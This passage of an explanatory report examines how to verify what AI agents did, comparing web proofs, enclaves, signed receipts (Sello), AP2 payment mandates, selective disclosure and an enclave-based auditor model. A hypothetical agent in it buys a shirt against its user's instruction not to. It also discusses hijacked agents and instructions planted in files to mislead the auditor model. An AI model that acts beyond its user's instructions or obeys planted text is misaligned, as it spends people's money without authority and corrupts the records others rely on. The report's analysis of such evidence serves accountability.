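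Grigor and colleagues used both methods in VeriTrade, their demonstration trading agent. The agent gets prices and market sentiment from public websites through a TEE proxy, since this information isn't secret. It uses web proofs for its calls to Claude Haiku 4.5, which contain an access key and may contain private instructions. A trading decision took 5.8 seconds with a web proof and 4.2 seconds with a TEE proxy. The team judged the extra time acceptable for an agent that trades periodically.

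Peer, a service for exchanging ordinary money and cryptocurrency, made the opposite choice and moved its payment checks from web proofs to an AWS enclave, which cut the wait from about 30 seconds to under one second. TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?* (2026) disputes Peer's claim that privacy is as good as before, because the enclave now decrypts the customer's session token and the whole response. TLSNotary admits that it isn't neutral, but it is right about this, since customers who used to keep their credentials on their own devices now have to trust Amazon's hardware with them.

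TLSNotary also concedes that the move made false confirmations harder. Peer used to be its own notary, so one corrupt operator could have approved a payment that never happened. This weakens the argument in *VET Your Agent* that trusting a notary always requires less than trusting a TEE. A notary does require less trust for privacy, since it can't read the data, but a single unknown notary could be easier to corrupt than a TEE.

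A developer can run the notary inside a TEE. The notary still can't read Mara's bank page, and its operator would have to break the hardware to sign a false session. When Grigor and colleagues tried this, the 32-message session took 152 seconds instead of 136.1, an increase of about 12 per cent.

Zero-knowledge proofs of a computation don't need a notary or special hardware, but they are far too slow for large models. The paper cites about 15 seconds per token for LeNet-5, an image-recognition network with only 61,000 parameters, although "token" is an odd unit for a network that classifies images. A notarised call to Mistral's model with 8 billion parameters took about 3 seconds, because the notary doesn't check the model's calculations. The resulting web proof shows only what the provider's server sent, whereas a zero-knowledge proof would show that a particular model had produced it.

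Such proofs are more practical for small programs, such as one that searches a page for a hotel charge. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents use a zero-knowledge virtual machine to prove which code they are running. This kind of machine runs an ordinary program and produces a proof of the execution. The paper reports that a verifier can check a proof in milliseconds, although producing one takes much longer than running the program. As with a program in a TEE, the input could still be false, so Mara's employer would also need a web proof of the bank page.

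### Genuine results that mislead

Grigor and colleagues assume that every outside service behaves correctly. This is reasonable for the bank but a larger assumption for the model's provider. A web proof can establish that a response naming Claude Haiku 4.5 came from the provider's server, but the proof would look the same if the provider had used a cheaper model.

The host can also choose which results to show. A language model may answer the same request differently each time, so Mara could run the agent repeatedly until it made a mistake in her favour, then submit only that trace, in which every proof would be genuine. VET can't prevent this because it authenticates only the results the host presents. The paper acknowledges that hosts can withhold or delay the others.

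VET also has no built-in protection against reusing old proofs, so Mara could present last year's hotel charge again unless the employer checked the payment date. Grigor and colleagues suggest adding trusted timestamps or public random numbers to future versions. If the employer acted as the notary, it would already know when each session took place. It could also notice that Mara had opened several sessions before submitting a claim, but it could not detect other runs she had tried without using it as the notary.

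### Using web proofs in an ordinary browser

Mara can't make a web proof with Chrome alone. TLSNotary is a separate extension (Chrome Web Store, *TLSNotary*) that had 164 users in mid-June 2026 (Extscope, *TLSNotary*). Chrome warns that it can read and change all her data on all websites. TLSNotary says users approve each call manually, but an employer would still be asking staff to install software with this access in the browser they use for banking.

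The extension also needs a relay, because browsers don't let extensions open the kind of direct connection that TLSNotary uses. Only encrypted data passes through the relay, but if it runs on somebody else's server, the bank sees that server's address instead of Mara's, which could lead to the same blocking as in proxy mode. The browser version also took about three times as long as the ordinary program in TLSNotary's (2025) tests with a fast connection, and about twice as long on average in its (2026) tests of different response sizes.

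TLSNotary's *Introduction* says the protocol supports only TLS 1.2, so it can't connect to a bank that accepts only the newer TLS 1.3. In May 2026, the PSE lab's roadmap, *TLSNotary*, listed the work on TLS 1.3 as paused and a production-ready version as planned for the second half of the year. The developers have since released a first beta.

TLSNotary's *Notary Server (Deprecated)* reports that the developers have shut down the public notary that Grigor and colleagues used for some of their tests, and have removed the notary server from the project. They now direct users of the extension to a Verifier Server, which includes the relay. Mara's employer could run this server and check her bank page during the session, but anyone who wants an independent notary's signature has to find an organisation willing to run a notary.

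## Receipts signed by the service that was called: Sello

A web proof needs a notary because the site does nothing to help. If Mara's employer cooperates, its portal can sign a record of each claim it receives, and she doesn't need the notary. Sello, a protocol whose first draft appeared in May 2026, has the site that an agent calls sign a receipt, encrypt it for the agent's owner and publish it in a public log. Malware on Mara's laptop can't forge the receipt, because the signing key is on the employer's server.

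A Sello receipt is a site's statement about what an agent did there. IETF's *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* uses the word "receipt" differently, to mean a log's signed proof, for example that the log contains a certain entry.

### A token that contains Mara's key

To submit the claim in step C, the agent presents an access token. An issuer, such as the employer's login server, signs the token so that the portal can check it. For Sello, the issuer also includes Mara's public key:

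```json
{
  "iss": "login.employer.example",
  "jti": "(a long random number)",
  "owner_hpke_pk": "(Mara's public key)",
  "sello_logs": ["https://log.example"]
}
```

Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only Mara has the private key that decrypts it. The last line lists the logs where the portal may publish its receipts.

Because Mara's key is in the token, a hijacked agent can't replace it without breaking the issuer's signature. If the agent instead sent the key separately with each request, a hijacked agent could send an attacker's key. The portal would then encrypt its receipts for the attacker, and Mara would find log entries she couldn't open. Putting the key in the token also means the portal doesn't need to keep it on file. A dishonest issuer could still insert the wrong key, but Mara can read the token and check.

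### From the claim to the log

A claim for 84.20 euros would go as follows.

1. The agent sends the claim and the token to the portal.
2. The portal checks the issuer's signature on the token.
3. The portal stores the claim and prepares its reply.
4. It writes down the type of action, the time, a hash of the claim and a hash of the reply.
5. It encrypts this text with Mara's public key.
6. It adds a short unencrypted header and signs the whole message.
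7. It sends the message to the log, which adds it and returns a proof of inclusion.

```
body      = action type, time, H(claim), H(reply)
sealed    = Encrypt(Mara's public key, body)
header    = portal's key ID, H(token), log address
signature = Sign(portal's secret key, header, sealed)
receipt   = header, sealed, signature
```

The same sequence seems to apply when the portal refuses a claim, so Mara could also learn about failed attempts, which PunkGo does not log.

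To find the receipt later, her software hashes the token and searches each log she trusts for entries with that hash. It checks that the log's address matches the one in the header, and that the entry belongs to a version of the log that independent witnesses have signed. It then looks up the portal's public key in a registry, checks the portal's signature and decrypts the body. If any of these checks fails, the receipt is invalid.

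The decrypted body contains only hashes, so Mara has to keep the claim itself to show what it contained. She needs the exact text, because `"amount":84.2` and `"amount":84.20` have different hashes. If she has kept it and the employer's database later shows 842 euros, the hash of her copy will match the receipt, and the employer can't easily explain why its own portal signed a receipt for a different claim.

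The portal's signature matters more here than the log entry. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) tested receipts in which the receiver of a message confirms that it admitted the message. The verifier gave the expected answer in all 2,000 test calls, including 1,600 that tested missing or altered evidence. But the software that issued the messages added ten log entries for requests that it then refused. A log entry written by Mara's own software would therefore be poor evidence that the portal had accepted her claim.

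The receipt can confirm that a claim for 842 euros arrived, but not who chose the amount. By default, Sello uses a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it, so Mara could copy the token from her laptop and submit the claim herself. The DPoP standard ties a token to a secret signing key, but that key would also be on her laptop.

An agent that fills in the form in Mara's signed-in browser may send her session cookie but no token. To issue a receipt, the portal would have to give the agent a token or store Mara's public key with her session. Sello is therefore better suited to agents that call a site's tools or API than to agents like Comet's.

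### Why revocation uses the log's clock

Suppose a thief copies the portal's signing key on Monday, and the employer revokes the key on Wednesday. On Friday the thief signs a false receipt for 842 euros and dates it to the previous Sunday. If Mara's software relied on the date in the receipt, it would accept the forgery. If it rejected everything the key had ever signed, it would also reject her genuine receipts from before the theft.

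Sello uses the time the log added the receipt. The log added the forgery on Friday, after the revocation, so Mara's software rejects it. The thief can write any date in the receipt but can't change the log's clock. Forgeries that reached the log between Monday and Wednesday still pass. Later ones may also pass for up to a day, because owners can keep a copy of the registry for 24 hours before checking for revoked keys.

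Sello's developer presents using the log's time for revocation as new. Sigstore, a service for signing software, already does something similar for short-lived certificates. It checks whether the certificate was valid when Sigstore's log, Rekor, added the entry, or when a trusted service timestamped it.

Sello's software is designed to work with Rekor, but Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* says that the new version of the log no longer returns signed timestamps with its proofs. Sigstore's own programs get timestamps from a separate service, and Sello would have to do the same. The new version also doesn't accept entries in the format Sello uses for its receipts. Sigstore is still running the old version but will eventually stop accepting new entries in the old one.

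The registry is another weak point. In the first version it is a single file that lists each site's public key, and one organisation signs it. If that organisation listed a false key for the portal, whoever held the matching secret key could forge the portal's receipts. The developer regards the file as a stopgap.

### Size and speed

A complete receipt takes up 467 bytes, however large the claim or its attachments are, because the body contains hashes of fixed length. The log's proof added 253 bytes in the developer's tests, which also measured the time for each receipt:

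| Operation | Median | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| The site creates a receipt | 0.45 ms | 1.53 ms |
| The owner verifies and decrypts a receipt | 0.28 ms | 1.03 ms |

At this rate, a portal that handled 1,000 calls a second would need nearly half of one processor core to create the receipts. Mara could check 100,000 of them in about 32 seconds. These figures come from the developer's laptop, an Apple M2 that was also running other programs, so a dedicated server might do better. But the test used a simulated log inside the same program, so the figures don't include the time a real log takes to respond.

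According to Sigstore, the new version of Rekor takes a few seconds to respond because it adds entries in batches. Waiting for it would noticeably slow every call an agent makes, so Sello lets the portal reply immediately and publish the receipt in the background. If the portal crashes before publishing the receipt, or the employer decides not to publish it, the claim may go through without a receipt in the log.

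The portal could reduce this risk by sending the signed receipt to Mara's laptop with its reply. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes signed receipts for decisions by an AI system's policy checks, and points out that a client who keeps one can challenge the operator to produce the matching record. Mara could do the same if the log had no entry for her claim.

### What outsiders can see

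Anyone can download entries from a public log, so the encryption has to protect Mara from strangers as well as from the log's operator. It covers only part of each receipt:

| Information | Who can read it in the log |
|---|---|
| Which site signed the receipt | Everyone |
| The hash of the agent's token | Everyone |
| The log's address and the time it added the receipt | Everyone |
| The type of action and the time according to the site | Mara |
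| The hashes of the claim and the reply | Mara |
| The amount, the hotel and the dates of her stay | Nobody, because the receipt contains only hashes |

A stranger could see that an agent had used this employer's portal three times on Tuesday evening, but not whose agent it was. If the agent used the same token on several sites, the stranger could also see that one agent had visited all of them. That combination of sites might identify Mara, for example if only one employee used both a certain clinic and a certain bank. Using a separate token for each site would prevent the stranger from linking the visits, but Mara would have to keep all the tokens to find her receipts.

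Any site that receives the token can also hash it and search the log for the agent's visits elsewhere. The draft suggests private information retrieval, a technique for searching a database without revealing the query to its operator. Nobody has built this for Sello. It would hide Mara's searches from the log's operator, but a site that has her token could still look up the receipts.

The hashes also prevent Mara from proving part of a reply without revealing the rest. If her bank issued a Sello receipt for step A, the receipt would contain a hash of the bank's whole reply. To prove that the reply contained the hotel charge, she would have to show her employer all of it, including her balance. With a web proof, she could reveal only the line with the charge.

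A court would also want to check that Mara had decrypted a receipt honestly. She could hand over her private key, but the court could then read all the receipts encrypted for that key. Sello mentions viewer keys that an owner can delegate, which would help if each key opened only the relevant receipts. If Mara loses her private key, nobody can read her old receipts.

The draft also suggests encrypting each receipt for a regulator as well as for the owner. The regulator could then investigate without asking Mara or the employer for help. But Mara couldn't refuse, and someone who stole the regulator's key could read many people's receipts. The developer hasn't built this either.

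### Whether Mara has all the receipts

Suppose the agent submitted two claims, one for 84.20 euros and another for 842, and the log returned only the first receipt. Every check on that receipt would succeed, and Mara would have no sign of the second claim. A proof of inclusion shows that a receipt is in the log, but not that the log returned every receipt with her token's hash.

The operator may have hidden the missing receipt, its search index may have missed it, or Mara may have searched the wrong log. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs*, a guide from a project that develops software for such logs, warns that a log can't prove it has returned all matching entries, even if the operator runs a search service. Anyone who needs every match has to download the whole log.

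Mara could do that while the log was small. A million receipts would take up about 470 megabytes, and her laptop could find hers by the token's hash without decrypting the rest. Downloading everything would also keep the operator from learning which receipts she is looking for. With 100 million receipts, though, she would have to download about 47 gigabytes, which is a lot for checking an expense claim.

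The portal could also publish each receipt in several independent logs, so that one dishonest log operator couldn't hide a receipt unless all the others hid it too. This doesn't help if the portal never publishes the receipt, and it leaves more public copies of the unencrypted header.

The most convenient remedy would be a search result that the operator signs as complete up to a given log size, but Sello's first version doesn't offer this. Its developer hoped that an IETF project to design a common interface for transparency logs would help. The February draft, *SCITT Reference APIs* (Birkholz and Geater, 2026), still mentioned optional query interfaces. The June version, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), specifies only how to get the log's keys, add an entry and fetch the log's proof for it.

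A signature on the search result would give Mara evidence against an operator who lied, but she would still have to discover the lie. Transparency.dev's *Verifiable Index* describes an experimental way to make the search itself checkable. A program reads the whole log and builds an index like the one at the back of a book. For Sello, it could list the position of every receipt for each token:

```
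H(token 1):  17, 204
H(token 2):  58
```

A single hash commits the operator to the whole index for a log of a given size. The operator returns a proof with each search result, so it can't drop position 204 from the answer without Mara noticing. The operator could still have left 204 out when it built the index. To catch that, somebody else has to build the same index from the full log and compare the hashes. One check protects everyone who uses the index.

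Sigstore removed the search index from the new version of Rekor and plans to offer a verifiable index in a separate service. That service could eventually solve Mara's search problem if it indexed token hashes.

### When the site is the other party

Even a complete set of receipts contains only what the sites chose to sign. Mara's employer controls the portal and its signing key, so it could receive a claim for 84.20 euros and sign a receipt for 842. Mara's copy of the claim wouldn't match the receipt, but she could have written that copy afterwards, so a third party judging the dispute wouldn't know whom to believe.

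However, the employer would have to plan this fraud in advance. Once the portal has published a receipt for 84.20, the employer can't replace it weeks later when the dispute begins. Mara can also check the receipt on the evening she files the claim and complain immediately if the hash is wrong. Sello protects her well against an employer that changes its records later, but much less against one that lies from the start.

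The draft proposes comparing receipts from several services, since a false action would probably lack receipts from some of the services it should have involved. This might work for a trip, where an airline, a hotel and a payment company would each have handled part of the booking. But Mara's claim involves only the portal in step C. A receipt from her bank could support the hotel charge, but it wouldn't show what amount the agent submitted.

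A site could also sign the same event twice. Because the encryption uses fresh random numbers, the two receipts would look different in the log. Mara's software therefore treats receipts as duplicates if they have the same site, token, action, hashes and time to the second. But if the agent mistakenly submitted the same claim twice in the same second and the portal gave identical replies, she would see only one submission.

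### Why a site would issue receipts

No service had adopted Sello when the draft appeared, and its developer acknowledged that services had no reason to. The programming work is probably not the main obstacle. According to Sello, a site's programmers can wrap an existing function in a line or two of code, then supply a signing key and the addresses of the token issuer and the log. By June 2026 packages were available for TypeScript and Python, but the Python package only issues receipts, so owners need a separate tool to read them.

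The employer already has its own log of claims, so a receipt adds little to what it knows. The receipt mainly gives Mara evidence she could use against the employer. A careful employer might welcome receipts as a way to settle disputes quickly, but many would see only extra work and legal risk.

The developer suggests three incentives. A law could require receipts, payment companies could refuse to settle purchases without them, or customers could pay more to sites that issue them. The payment rule seems the most practical for shops, because they would lose sales by ignoring it. It wouldn't affect an expense portal, which doesn't take payments from the agent. Customers are unlikely to pay more for receipts until they have needed one.

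Some shops might also issue receipts as a way to identify agents, which a company like Amazon wants to do. A shop that issued receipts could require every agent to present a token. An agent's maker might accept this, despite the risk that shops would block its agent, to get proof of what the agent had bought.

### An action that no site sees

In step B, no outside service sees the agent open the hotel receipt on Mara's laptop, although the portal can later sign a hash of the uploaded file. If the agent also opened a medical letter in the same folder and sent nothing from it, no service would have anything to sign. An empty log looks the same whether an agent did nothing or worked only on local files.

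The draft outlines a partial remedy in which certain services would publish a short signed message every few seconds during a session, even if the agent hadn't called them. A gap in the messages would suggest that somebody was blocking receipts. The agent's operator could block these messages too, so the draft also discusses sending them directly to the owner. Nobody has built this, and even without gaps, the messages wouldn't show which files the agent had opened.

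Another unbuilt idea is to compare the receipts with the agent's own log. If a call in the agent's log has no matching receipt, the service may not issue receipts, or the public log may have failed to return one, so the draft goes too far in saying that the agent must have been lying or the service colluding with somebody. The comparison wouldn't help with step B, since neither a real file access nor an invented one would have a receipt.

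The model's provider does receive the tool result from step B, so it could sign a receipt for that message. Mara could then prove what her laptop reported about the file, and when, even if the provider later lost or changed its records.

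## Showing part of a record: payment mandates and an auditor in an enclave

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than 30 dollars but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026), which Fortune republished in August, uses this example to show that several accurate records can fail to settle a dispute. The shop has an order from the user's account, the payment service has a charge, and the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, but none of these records links the charge to the task. A receipt signed by the shop wouldn't help, because nobody doubts that the shop received the order.

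The shop accepted the order because the agent presented a valid access token, which the user may have approved weeks earlier. The instruction not to buy never left the provider's servers. Luitel proposes that the provider turn each instruction into limits that other companies' software can check, show them to the user for approval, and sign them. The shop would check the limits before taking payment, and every company would store the same random task reference so that an investigator could match their records. But this scheme would spread more information about the user, and even a random reference can link a user's activity across services, so Luitel wants it to be short-lived.

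### A signed permission to buy

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, provides part of this. It uses mandates, which are signed statements of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay. In April 2026, Google donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. In July, Lumar's *AP2*, a guide for website owners, described adoption as still in early pilots. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specifies version 0.2, the published version as of August 2026.

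The protocol splits the authorisation between two mandates. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop. The payment mandate covers the payee, the amount and the card, and goes to the companies that handle the payment. The card company doesn't need to learn which shirt the user bought. Both mandates contain the same hash of the shop's cart, so an investigator can match them later.

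A user who is present approves the final cart. A user who wants the agent to buy something later approves an open mandate, which sets limits, and the agent then signs a closed mandate for one particular cart. A shortened open payment mandate for a shirt might look like this:

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range",
      "currency": "USD", "max": 3000 },
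    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [ { "id": "shop_1", "name": "Shirt Shop" },
                   { "id": "shop_2", "name": "Other Shop" } ] }
  ],
  "cnf": "(the agent's public key)",
  "exp": "(when the mandate expires)"
}
```

A purchase with this mandate would go as follows.

1. The agent drafts the mandates, and a trusted surface, a screen that no language model controls, shows them to the user. If she approves, the trusted surface obtains the signatures.
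2. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs its contents and price.
3. The agent signs closed mandates that contain the cart's hash.
4. A credential provider, such as the user's digital wallet, checks the payment mandate against her limits and releases a payment token for this purchase.
5. The shop checks the checkout mandate against its own cart and the user's limits, then requests payment.
6. The payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this cart and takes the money. The processor and the shop each return a signed receipt.

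The limit of 3000 in the example means 30 dollars, because the protocol defines it in cents. But AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* also has an example with a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. A programmer who followed that example could read 3000 as 3,000 dollars. The inconsistency is easy to correct, but it could cause the kind of dispute that mandates should settle.

In the original dispute, the user did not want to buy anything and would not have approved a mandate, so a shop that required one would have refused the order. But if the shop also accepted ordinary orders with a saved card, the agent could still have bought the shirt. The agent might also have misunderstood her request and drafted a mandate to buy, which she approved without reading it properly. The mandate would then be evidence for the shop. AP2 lets developers decide how an agent turns a request into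 limits, and the mandates have no standard field for the user's original words, so she would still need the provider's record of the conversation to show what she had asked for.

### Who signs, and who holds the keys

| Document | Signer |
|---|---|
| The cart | The shop |
| A mandate that the user approves | The user's credential or the agent's provider |
| A closed mandate in the user's absence | The agent's key |
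| The checkout receipt | The shop |
| The payment receipt | The payment processor |

The second row matters most in a dispute. In one arrangement, an outside issuer, perhaps a bank, gives the user a digital credential. Her wallet, phone or browser holds the credential and signs the mandate after she approves it. In the other, the provider signs with its own key, for example on its servers. AP2 requires the provider to keep this key out of the agent's reach, and AP2's examples of open mandates name `agent-provider-key-1` as the signing key.

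Signing with the provider's key is simpler to introduce because users don't need a credential first. But the signature is only the provider's statement that the user approved. A dishonest provider could sign a mandate the user had never seen, so the signature is weak evidence in a dispute between them. A signature from the user's own credential is better evidence, although she still depends on the screen to show accurately what she is signing.

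The agent's key needs less protection because the open mandate limits what the key can be used for. The documentation suggests that ordinary code check each closed mandate before signing it, but doesn't require the key to be kept in secure hardware. If malware on Mara's laptop used the key, it could spend up to 30 dollars at either of the two named shops, and might try to spend that amount at both. The protocol forbids an agent to do this and allows payment companies to reject the second purchase, but doesn't require them to. Since AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably stop hidden instructions from taking over an agent, it should probably require payment companies to reject the second purchase.

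In a dispute, an investigator recomputes the hash of the cart and checks that the mandates and receipts belong together. AP2 doesn't specify how long companies must keep these documents or how a user can get them. Luitel points out that it also doesn't specify who bears the loss.

### Revealing two fields out of three

The mandates use SD-JWT, a format for signed records from which the holder can reveal chosen fields. Web proofs let Mara do much the same with a bank page, but here the issuer prepares the record for it in advance. Suppose the agent's provider signs a record of the shirt purchase with three fields: the amount, the merchant and the instruction. It generates a separate salt, a long random number, for each field, then hashes each field with its salt and signs the hashes:

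```
d1 = H(salt1, "amount", "28.00 USD")
d2 = H(salt2, "merchant", "Shirt Shop")
d3 = H(salt3, "instruction", "find a shirt, don't buy it")

signature = Sign(provider's key, d1, d2, d3)
```

The user wants to show the payment service the amount and the merchant. She sends all three hashes, the signature, and the first two fields with their salts. The payment service recomputes d1 and d2 and checks the signature over all three hashes. If she had changed the amount, d1 wouldn't match. The payment service can't read the instruction, but she can later send its text and salt3 to a court, which can confirm that the text hasn't changed since the provider signed.

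Without salts, someone could find a hidden price or merchant by hashing guesses, just as they could recover Mara's 84.20 euros from a bare hash. A shirt for less than 30 dollars has only 3,000 possible prices, and anyone can get a list of shops. With a salt of 16 random bytes, a guesser would have to try each price with about 3.4 × 10^38 salts. Each field needs its own salt, because if the amount and the merchant shared one, revealing it with the amount would let the payment service guess the merchant.

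The cart's hash needs similar protection because all the payment companies see it, as it links the two mandates. The hash covers the shop's signature as well as the cart, and AP2 requires a type of signature that includes fresh randomness. A card company therefore can't find out what the user bought by hashing likely carts and looking for a match.

Selective disclosure also keeps the rest of an open mandate private. When the agent buys from Shirt Shop, it reveals that shop's entry in the list and leaves Other Shop as a hash. The trusted surface can add decoy hashes so nobody can count the alternatives. The agent can't avoid a limit by hiding entries, because the check fails if it reveals no permitted shop. Dividing the mandates also hides the user's maximum price from the shop, which might otherwise charge her 29.99 for a 20-dollar shirt. A shop that processes its own payments would still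 see the maximum price.

The documentation applies the same technique to cards. Its sample user credential has a type named after EMVCo, the card networks' standards body. The wallet reveals the card's last four digits, its network and an identifier for the credential, and hides the rest.

### How a signature can link purchases

Salted hashes hide the fields, but the hashes and the signature are the same every time the user shows the record. Two shops that compare signatures can tell they share a customer, even if she revealed different fields to each. *Agent-SD-JWT* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2025) describes this problem for the digital cards that agents use to introduce themselves to each other.

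AP2 limits the problem by using a new mandate for each task. But an agent paying a monthly subscription may present the same open mandate twelve times, and a card credential can last for years. The issuer could give the user a batch of single-use credentials, but her wallet would have to fetch more whenever it ran out.

With a BBS signature, she can instead prove that she has a signature without showing it. Real versions use elliptic curves, but ordinary powers and remainders after division by 23 illustrate the idea. The issuer has the secret key 3. It combines the three fields into a single number, 9, and picks the random number 4. The signature is the number that gives 9 when raised to the power of 3 + 4. For each shop, the user picks a new random number and raises the signature to that power:

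```
signature:                  13, because 13^7 = 9     (mod 23)

shop 1, random number 2:    a = 13^2 = 8     b = 6
shop 2, random number 3:    a = 13^3 = 12    b = 3

checks:                     8^3 = 6    12^3 = 3      (mod 23)
```

The user calculates *b* from the combined fields, the issuer's 4 and her own random number, all of which she already has. Each shop checks that *b* equals *a* raised to the issuer's secret power. In the real version, the shop uses an operation called a pairing to check this with the issuer's public key, without learning the secret. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that the pair belongs to a record containing the revealed fields.

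The first shop has seen 8 and 6, and the second has seen 12 and 3. Another customer's signature could have produced either pair with a different random number, so the shops can't match the two pairs.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) uses a variant called BBS+ in certificates for agents. The basic certificate contains a hash of all the agent's tools. A verifier compares it with a hash of the agent's current tools and refuses access if they differ. In the shirt example, if the certificate had covered only search tools and the agent had then installed one for buying, a shop that checked the certificate would have refused it access.

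But the shop has to see the whole list to compute the hash, and the list may reveal a company's private tools. BBS+ lets the agent prove that its certificate is valid and covers the relevant ability while hiding the other entries. Verification took 97 microseconds for the basic version and 13.8 milliseconds for the enhanced one, delays that few shoppers would notice. The second figure includes the time for a zero-knowledge check on the model as well as for BBS+.

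The certificate provides less assurance about tools on a laptop. For a closed-source tool, the hash covers only the public description, such as the name, version and input format, so the code could change without changing the hash. The list of current tools would presumably also come from Mara's laptop, which could leave one out.

BBS signatures also don't hide what the user chooses to reveal. If she shows two shops the card credential's identifier, as in AP2's sample, they can use it to match her purchases. AP2 permits other credential formats but specifies only SD-JWT, so its mandates don't currently have the protection of BBS.

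### A model that reads the record and answers yes or no

Selective disclosure works well for amounts and names but not for a long conversation. To decide whether the user authorised the shirt purchase, somebody may have to read everything she wrote to the agent, including her address and why she needed a shirt. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) proposes giving this job to a language model. An auditor program in a trusted execution environment (TEE) uses the model to read the private material and releases only a signed verdict.

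The prover is the party that holds the material, and the verifier is the party that has questions about it. In the shirt dispute, the agent's provider could be the prover and the payment service the verifier.

1. The provider issues a signed ticket that limits the number of questions, for example to 40, and the number of times the auditor may consult the files for each one.
2. The auditor starts in the TEE. Remote attestation lets both parties check that it runs the published code.
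3. The provider hashes every file and gives the auditor the list of hashes.
4. The payment service asks whether the user authorised the purchase.
5. The auditor lists, searches and reads files through the provider's software. It stops the audit if a file doesn't match its hash.
6. The auditor answers true, false, unsure or error. A filter blocks any other output.
7. The provider countersigns the result, and the auditor signs a certificate for the payment service.

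Both sides also keep a hash chain of every request and response, which starts with the list of files:

```
H0 = H(hash of the file list, ticket)
H1 = H(H0, request 1, response 1)
H2 = H(H1, request 2, response 2)
```

The provider therefore can't switch to a different version of the conversation halfway through. The auditor encrypts its full reasoning with the provider's key, so the payment service can't read it unless the provider agrees to decrypt it, for example in court.

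Rowstron describes two modes. Mode A runs a small model inside the TEE and keeps all private material there. In Mode B, the auditor sends what it reads to a more capable model over the internet. The payment service still receives only the verdict, but the company that runs the model sees part of the conversation. Rowstron calls this a significant compromise and expects that model companies will eventually run their largest models in TEEs. For a dispute about a shirt, Mode B may reveal little new information, because a model company has usually seen the conversation already, but it would be a much worse choice for Mara's bank statements.

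Even short answers reveal something. If a question has four possible answers, each answer carries at most two bits, so 40 questions reveal at most 80 bits, far too few to extract a 256-bit secret key. But twenty yes-or-no questions are enough to find a bank balance below 10,000 euros to the cent, by halving the range each time. A single answer about someone's health can also be sensitive. Rowstron suggests that the prover could approve each question in advance, which would protect people better than limiting the number of questions.

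### Testing the auditor on 21 codebases

Rowstron tested the system on software instead of conversations, treating the code behind 21 computer science papers as private. The verifier's own model split five broad questions into dozens of smaller ones for the auditor. Two were whether the code implemented the paper and whether there was good evidence that it had produced the paper's results. The other three were whether the code was complete and tested, how good it was, and whether its cryptography was correct. Rowstron then repeated the audits with a randomly chosen wrong paper, and compared the original answers with those of Gemini CLI, a coding assistant with full access to the code.

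| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Right paper, two questions about the paper | 37 of 42 answers were "yes" |
| Wrong paper, the same two questions | All 42 answers were "no" |
| Wrong paper, three questions about the code alone | 18 of 63 answers changed |
| Comparison with Gemini CLI | Disagreement on 11 of 105 answers |

The system did well on the questions about the papers. Rowstron looked into the five unexpected answers in the first row and thought they seemed correct. For instance, one repository lacked the operating system changes that its paper described. In an earlier test, the auditor also flagged query limits that Rowstron's own draft described but the software didn't have yet.

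The third row is more worrying because whether a program's cryptography is correct doesn't depend on which paper the verifier has, yet the answer changed from "no" to "yes" for four projects. Rowstron describes the changed answers as less than 20 per cent of the total, but 18 of 63 is about 29 per cent. Many were borderline, so the same problem could affect people whose disputes are borderline.

Some errors were clear-cut. In one case, the verdict reported insecure home-made cryptography where Gemini CLI found a standard library. In another, the system correctly answered that the code didn't implement the paper but also judged the code complete, although Gemini CLI found the source files empty. The verifier's model writes these explanations from a series of one-word answers, so it has to guess at much of what it describes.

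The comparison is also limited because both systems used Gemini models, which may make the same mistakes, and nobody checked every answer by hand. The tests covered only Mode B, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on a processor that lacked the necessary TEE. Rowstron emulated the TEE and its attestation, so the results are evidence about the model's judgement but not the hardware's security. Each audit of five questions took about 20 to 91 minutes, which would be acceptable for a dispute but too slow for checking purchases as they happen.

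A dishonest prover can also plant instructions to the auditor's model in the files. Rowstron considers it infeasible to keep such text from the model and relies on the evidence the text leaves. The prover has to commit to every file before the audit and sign the hash chain afterwards, so a court could later find the planted text. But the payment service would first need a reason to be suspicious, and it would have only a certificate with the wrong answer. The provider could also leave an inconvenient conversation out of the files, and the auditor might never learn of it.

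### When the original record is wrong

Suppose the provider's software stored the instruction as "buy a shirt" when the user had written that she didn't want one. The provider could salt, hash and sign the false instruction, and every check on the revealed field would succeed. An auditor in a TEE would read the same text and could answer "true" without making a mistake. To contradict the provider, the user would need other evidence, such as a copy of her message that the provider had signed on receipt.

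Even an accurate mandate doesn't show what happened next. The open mandate shows that the user permitted a purchase, but not that the agent made one. The shop's receipt shows that the shop accepted the order, and the processor's receipt shows the result of the payment, but neither shows that the shirt arrived.

Mandates could still prevent the most expensive mistake in Mara's expense claim. AP2 covers only payments, but it lets others define new types of mandate, so her employer could create one for expenses. Mara might use her phone to approve a single hotel claim of up to 100 euros. The portal would then reject a claim for 842 euros, whether she, the agent or malware had entered the amount, and nobody would have to read her conversation or her bank page. If she had approved a limit of 842 euros, she would have little reason to blame the agent for claiming that much. But a claim for 95 euros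 would pass under either limit, even though the hotel charged 84.20 euros.

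## Duties to keep records: the AI AGENT Act and the EU AI Act

Companies adopt AP2 or Sello voluntarily and can stop keeping evidence of what an agent did at any time. Legislators could make record-keeping mandatory. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would require certain agents to record their actions and show the records to their users. The EU's AI Act is already law, but its requirement that companies keep logs of "high-risk" AI systems will not apply before December 2027.

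### An agent with duties to its user

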